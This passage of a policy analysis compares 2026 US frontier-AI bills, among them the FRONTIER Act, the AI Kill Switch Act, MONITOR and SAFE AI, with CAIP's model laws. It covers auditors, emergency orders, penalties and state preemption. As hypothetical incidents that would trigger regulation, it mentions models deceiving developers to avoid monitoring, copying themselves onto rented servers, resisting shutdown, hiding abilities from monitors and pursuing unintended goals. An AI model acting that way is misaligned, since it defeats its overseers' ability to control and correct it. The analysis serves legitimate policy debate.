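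The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. Critics of CAIP's 2024 act complained that its yearly review could only tighten the rules, and this bill has the opposite problem. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not cover them without a new law. The clause also cites "subsection (l)" for a definition that is in paragraph (12), and CAIP's act has cross-reference errors too.

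The bill forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a permit. The company only has to pay a fee and identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse a statement because the model is dangerous.

### How verification would work

An IVO would get access to a very large developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report on the developer's precautions at least every six months. If the IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate.

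A model passes the test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail only if the chance of disaster were above 5 percent. A more useful model can therefore pass with a greater catastrophic risk. CAIP's 2024 permit criteria covered robust alignment and catastrophic dangers but did not weigh them against commercial benefits.

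A negative opinion would not stop a release. The bill does not expressly require a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could require some corrective action. Officials could also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and sue a developer that violated its own framework. The gap Bullock found in the June draft is therefore smaller in this bill, but it remains.

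Developers would hire their own IVOs, which would tempt the IVOs to be lenient, as in CAIP's 2025 edition. Bullock thinks detailed federal rules could prevent this. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved were found to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Ball's voluntary plan would have protected the developers instead.

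The system would take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable IVO was licensed, developers would have a year to hire one. If the first licence came 60 days after the rules, the hiring deadline would fall about 20 months after the bill became law.

### Emergency orders and their limits

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model, with or without a referral. This power would cover frontier developers in every tier.

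The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The definition covers only dangers to which a model contributes by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or by evading control. A company would have to report many lesser events. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. For instance, if a model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, officials might learn of it within 72 hours and still be unable to stop the model.

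A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, so in the slowest case the Secretary would have five days after the decision to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the Secretary could issue a new provisional order against the same activity only if the facts were materially different.

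A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company might have to stop work for 45 days before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified the stoppage.

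Unlike CAIP's 2024 act, the FRONTIER Act sets no overall time limit, but each order must name a developer and its models, so the Secretary has no simple way to impose a general moratorium on frontier AI.

The order would also be less useful against a model that had copied itself onto rented servers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A cloud company that had unknowingly rented a server to the model might not be bound, whereas CAIP's act would have let officials restrict the company's hardware directly.

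Another clause seems to respond to the June restrictions. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an order that did not follow the procedure. This is a valuable protection, but an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as ordinary espionage or foreign policy.

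### Penalties, whistleblowers and state law

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could get up to 10 years in prison. Ten years is the low end of the range for the same offence in CAIP's 2024 model law.

The bill dropped the whistleblower section from the June draft. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the gap when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. But the bill would not protect an employee who used that channel from being fired.

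The bill also narrowed the draft's restriction on state laws. It would override state rules on AI developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but only where these concern catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. But the restriction has no expiry date, whereas the draft's would have ended after three years. The restriction also mentions state requirements for "approval" as a condition of training or release, so the bill would probably have prevented states from adopting a permit system like CAIP's, even though it did not create a federal one.

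### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the same week, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that dealt only with shutting models down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted to prevent "catastrophic harm". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely.

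The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after finding that one of these incidents had occurred outside testing:

- the model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it hid an ability or action from a monitoring system
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

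Most of these events can happen before anyone is hurt, so Homeland Security could sometimes act earlier than Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. But it would still have to wait for an incident. If testers learned that a model could help an amateur make a virus, but nobody had yet used it to make one, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no power to intervene.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also go directly to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, but the bill has no prison terms. It also sets no limit on how long an order can last.

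The bill covers only technology that a company already offers to others, so a model still in private testing would be exempt. A kill switch also wouldn't help much after a developer had published a model's weights.

### The 2026 proposals beside CAIP's two editions

In the table, "none reported" means that the published descriptions mention no such provision. The FRONTIER column describes the July version.

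| Subject | RAAIA, 2024 | RAIA, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Four permits | Deployment permit | None | None; large developers register | None |
| Agency | New agency | Frontier AI Administration | CAISI | Commerce Department | Homeland Security |
| Auditors | Private experts advise officials | Private auditors, with federal review | Licensed IVOs | Licensed IVOs | None |
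| Emergency power | Two months, or a year with the President | Set procedures, with compensation | None reported | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Orders after an incident, with no set end |
| Hardware monitoring | Form for each chip sale or movement | Wholesalers' reports and data-centre checks | None reported | None | None |
| Private suits | Yes, with strict liability | Only for losses of at least $1 billion | None reported | No new right to sue developers | No new right |
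| Criminal penalties | 10 to 25 years for felonies | None reported | None reported | Up to 10 years for defying an emergency order | None |
| State preemption | None reported | None reported | Three years, for laws on model development | No end date, for three kinds of catastrophic-risk rule | None |

Emergency powers are the main idea from the 2024 model law to reappear in the July bills. The FRONTIER Act also has milder versions of CAIP's registration, fees and conflict-of-interest rules. Neither bill has anything like CAIP's chip registry or strict liability, and neither protects whistleblowers.

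Neither bill mentions CAIP, and neither do Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act or the analyses by Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum. According to Bullock, some transparency provisions in the June draft come almost word for word from California's SB 53. The use of private auditors resembles CAIP's 2025 edition. But the government would license the auditors, as in Ball's plan of the same month, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing from CAIP.

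### Permits or verification

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, explains why Congress might license private verifiers instead of having the government run safety tests. Reliable tests do not exist yet, and the article argues that a market for verification would attract money and talent to the problem, which a few small groups now study with whatever access they can negotiate.

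This is a good reason to fund better testing, and it counts against asking officials to certify a model as safe. But an IVO would have the same trouble. If the tests are inconclusive, somebody still has to decide whether the model goes on sale. The developer would have had to wait under CAIP's permits, but could go ahead under the FRONTIER Act unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophe.

Bullock has a stronger argument for starting with verification. He thinks AI may require serious federal regulation within a few years, and that the government cannot build the necessary expertise in days or months. An office that had spent those years writing rules and reading assessments would be better prepared to run a permit system, if Congress later wanted one, than the new agency CAIP proposed in 2024. That would be true only if the office had good staff, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary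 Howard Lutnick had shown little concern about AI safety.

Supporters of stricter rules welcomed the July bill as an improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, citing the bill's auditing rules and narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation also preferred it to the June draft but still wanted changes to its provisions on state law and whistleblowers.

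### Congress in December 2026

The July bills moved slowly. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules for containing models (Kelley, August 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

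Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws, and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The proposals became much stronger in late autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

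| Proposal | Control over release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's version, without Obernolte's formal support |

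Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would revive the part of CAIP's proposals that the earlier 2026 texts had left out. It combines independent verifiers with federal approval before release, which makes it closer to CAIP's 2025 edition than to the 2024 act and its four permits. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach. It would at least put the approval requirement into statute.

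The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators, rather than private ones, inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which resembles the 2024 act's rule on unforeseeable misalignment. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the bill as a minimum standard that state laws could exceed.

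None of the three proposals is described as banning superintelligence outright, but the SAFE AI Act would come closest. Under that act, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

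Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. The Act has only one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have no formal Republican support.

The Congress that received these bills ends in early January 2027, so any not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress. Meanwhile, the administration has gone ahead with audits on its own. Its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.
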